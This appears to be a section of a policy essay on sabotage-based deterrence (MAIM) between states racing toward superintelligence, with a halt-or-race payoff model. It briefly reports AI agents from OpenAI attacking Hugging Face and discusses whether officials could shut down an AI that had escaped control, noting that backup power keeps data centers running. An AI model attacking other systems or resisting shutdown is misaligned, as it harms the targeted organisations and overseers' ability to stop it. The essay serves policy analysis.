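Several critics object that a strike could start a war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, warn of attacks launched too early on poor intelligence. Jason Ross Arnold warns of sudden jumps that take a government by surprise. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race itself, which would tempt states to attack even if nobody had given mutual sabotage a name. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals.

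That is a good answer to anyone who prefers an unregulated race. MIRI would instead compare deterrence with a treaty, and there the answer is weaker, because inspectors can resolve suspicions that spies can only report. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a mixed verdict on deterrence. It notes that deterrence works only if leaders already believe the threat, and there is always a chance that someone has not got the message. Better chips and algorithms would also make projects easier to hide, so the arrangement would probably not last. But it could buy time for technical safety work, and a race carries its own risk of escalation.

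*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because states could not count on retaliating or on knowing who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because it works by stopping a project in advance, like American action against Iran's nuclear program. Sabotage can damage a project whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur, but attribution still matters afterward, because a government that wrongly blames a rival may strike back at it.

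### What changed in 2026

Computer sabotage has become easier. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that in March 2026 Anthropic found its Mythos model could hack about as well as a nation state, and that in April it started Project Glasswing to head off a security crisis. A government with such a model could do more damage without using missiles, which strengthens MAIM's threat of sabotage. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their weaknesses, so the attackers' advantage may not last. When Amodei delays training to improve security, he also makes his company harder to sabotage, which a nervous rival might not welcome.

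The attack on Hugging Face raised a problem that none of these critics mentioned. If OpenAI's agents had attacked an AI laboratory in Beijing instead, the Chinese government would have seen an intrusion from the United States that looked like the start of a sabotage campaign. The incident channel that Washington announced in September could help, if the Americans noticed in time what OpenAI's agents had done.

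Cutting the power may achieve less than proponents of the strategy assume. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American officials could shut down an AI that had escaped control. In two recent events, data centers that lost their connection to the grid kept running on their own backup power. Foreign saboteurs would therefore have to keep the power off until the generators' fuel ran out or attack the site directly, which is more violent.

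The rivalry is already tense. In September, Biddle (2026) complained in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that the technology industry was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice that two nuclear powers had nearly gone to war. Deterrence depends on leaders reading each other correctly in such crises.

### Two states deciding whether to race

A small game, a relative of the one Grace used in 2022, shows what each side of this argument needs to be true. Two states each choose to halt or to race. Let *d* be the chance that a race destroys everyone, and suppose these are the payoffs to each state:

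| | The other halts | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 60 | 0 |
| Race | 100(1 − *d*) | 50(1 − *d*) |

If the other state races, racing is always better than halting, because halting alone is worth nothing. If the other state halts, racing is better only when 100(1 − *d*) is more than 60, that is, when *d* is below 0.4. So below 0.4 each state races whatever it expects the other to do, and each ends up with less than 50, when both halting would have given each 60.

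Above 0.4 a mutual halt is stable, because neither state gains by breaking it alone. Mutual racing is also stable, so each state does best to copy the other, as in the middle range of Grace's game. Its choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks the other is to halt. If it puts that probability at *t*, halting is worth 60*t* to it and racing is worth 50(1 − *d*)(1 + *t*), so halting is better when *t* is above 5(1 − *d*)/(1 + 5*d*).

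| Chance that a race destroys everyone | Confidence needed that the other will halt |
|---|---|
| 25% | No confidence is enough |
| 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 4% |

If the danger is 25%, as Amodei estimates, halting would not be worthwhile for a self-interested state even if it fully trusted the other side to halt too. At MIRI's estimate of above 90%, a 9% chance that the other side would cooperate is enough. These payoffs are invented, and a different value for the mutual halt would move the threshold. If it were worth 80, a halt could be stable at any danger above 20%.

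The payoff of zero for halting alone matters just as much. It treats living under a rival's superintelligence as no better than extinction, which is roughly how Aschenbrenner writes about a Chinese victory. Suppose instead that it is worth 30 if the rival's AI goes well. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is 80% in a close race and 50% in an unopposed one, in line with his claim that close races are much more dangerous. If the rival races, halting is then worth 30 × 0.5, or 15, and racing is worth 50 × 0.2, or 10. If the rival halts, halting is worth 60 and racing 50. The state should halt in either case. His claim about close races therefore supports holding back, unless losing the race is nearly as bad as extinction.

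Deterrence makes racing alone less attractive. At a danger of 20%, racing alone is worth 80 and a mutual halt is worth 60, so the halt would normally collapse. Suppose the other state sabotages the project with probability *k*, which returns both to a world without superintelligence, and the attack lowers the racer's payoff by a further 10. Racing is then worth 50*k* + 80(1 − *k*), which is less than 60 once *k* is above two-thirds. If the attack lowers the payoff by 40, the threshold falls to one-third. Sabotage could therefore hold back leaders who are not very afraid of losing control, whereas a treaty without enforcement could not.

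But if the attack costs the racer nothing except the project, the racer should always try, because the worst outcome is the 60 it would have had anyway. Rehman and colleagues made this objection, and Abecassis made a similar one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* goes further and argues that the arrangement does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. In this small game it can, but only if both sides can estimate *k* and the cost fairly accurately, and real governments would be guessing at both.

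The same payoffs show how far a state might go to carry out the threat. If it halts and lets its rival finish, it gets nothing. Suppose bombing the rival's project would certainly stop it but might start a war that lowers each side's payoff by 100. Attacking is then worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of war, so the state should attack if that chance is below 60%. A government that thinks this way will make a believable threat, and will also accept an even chance of war between nuclear powers.
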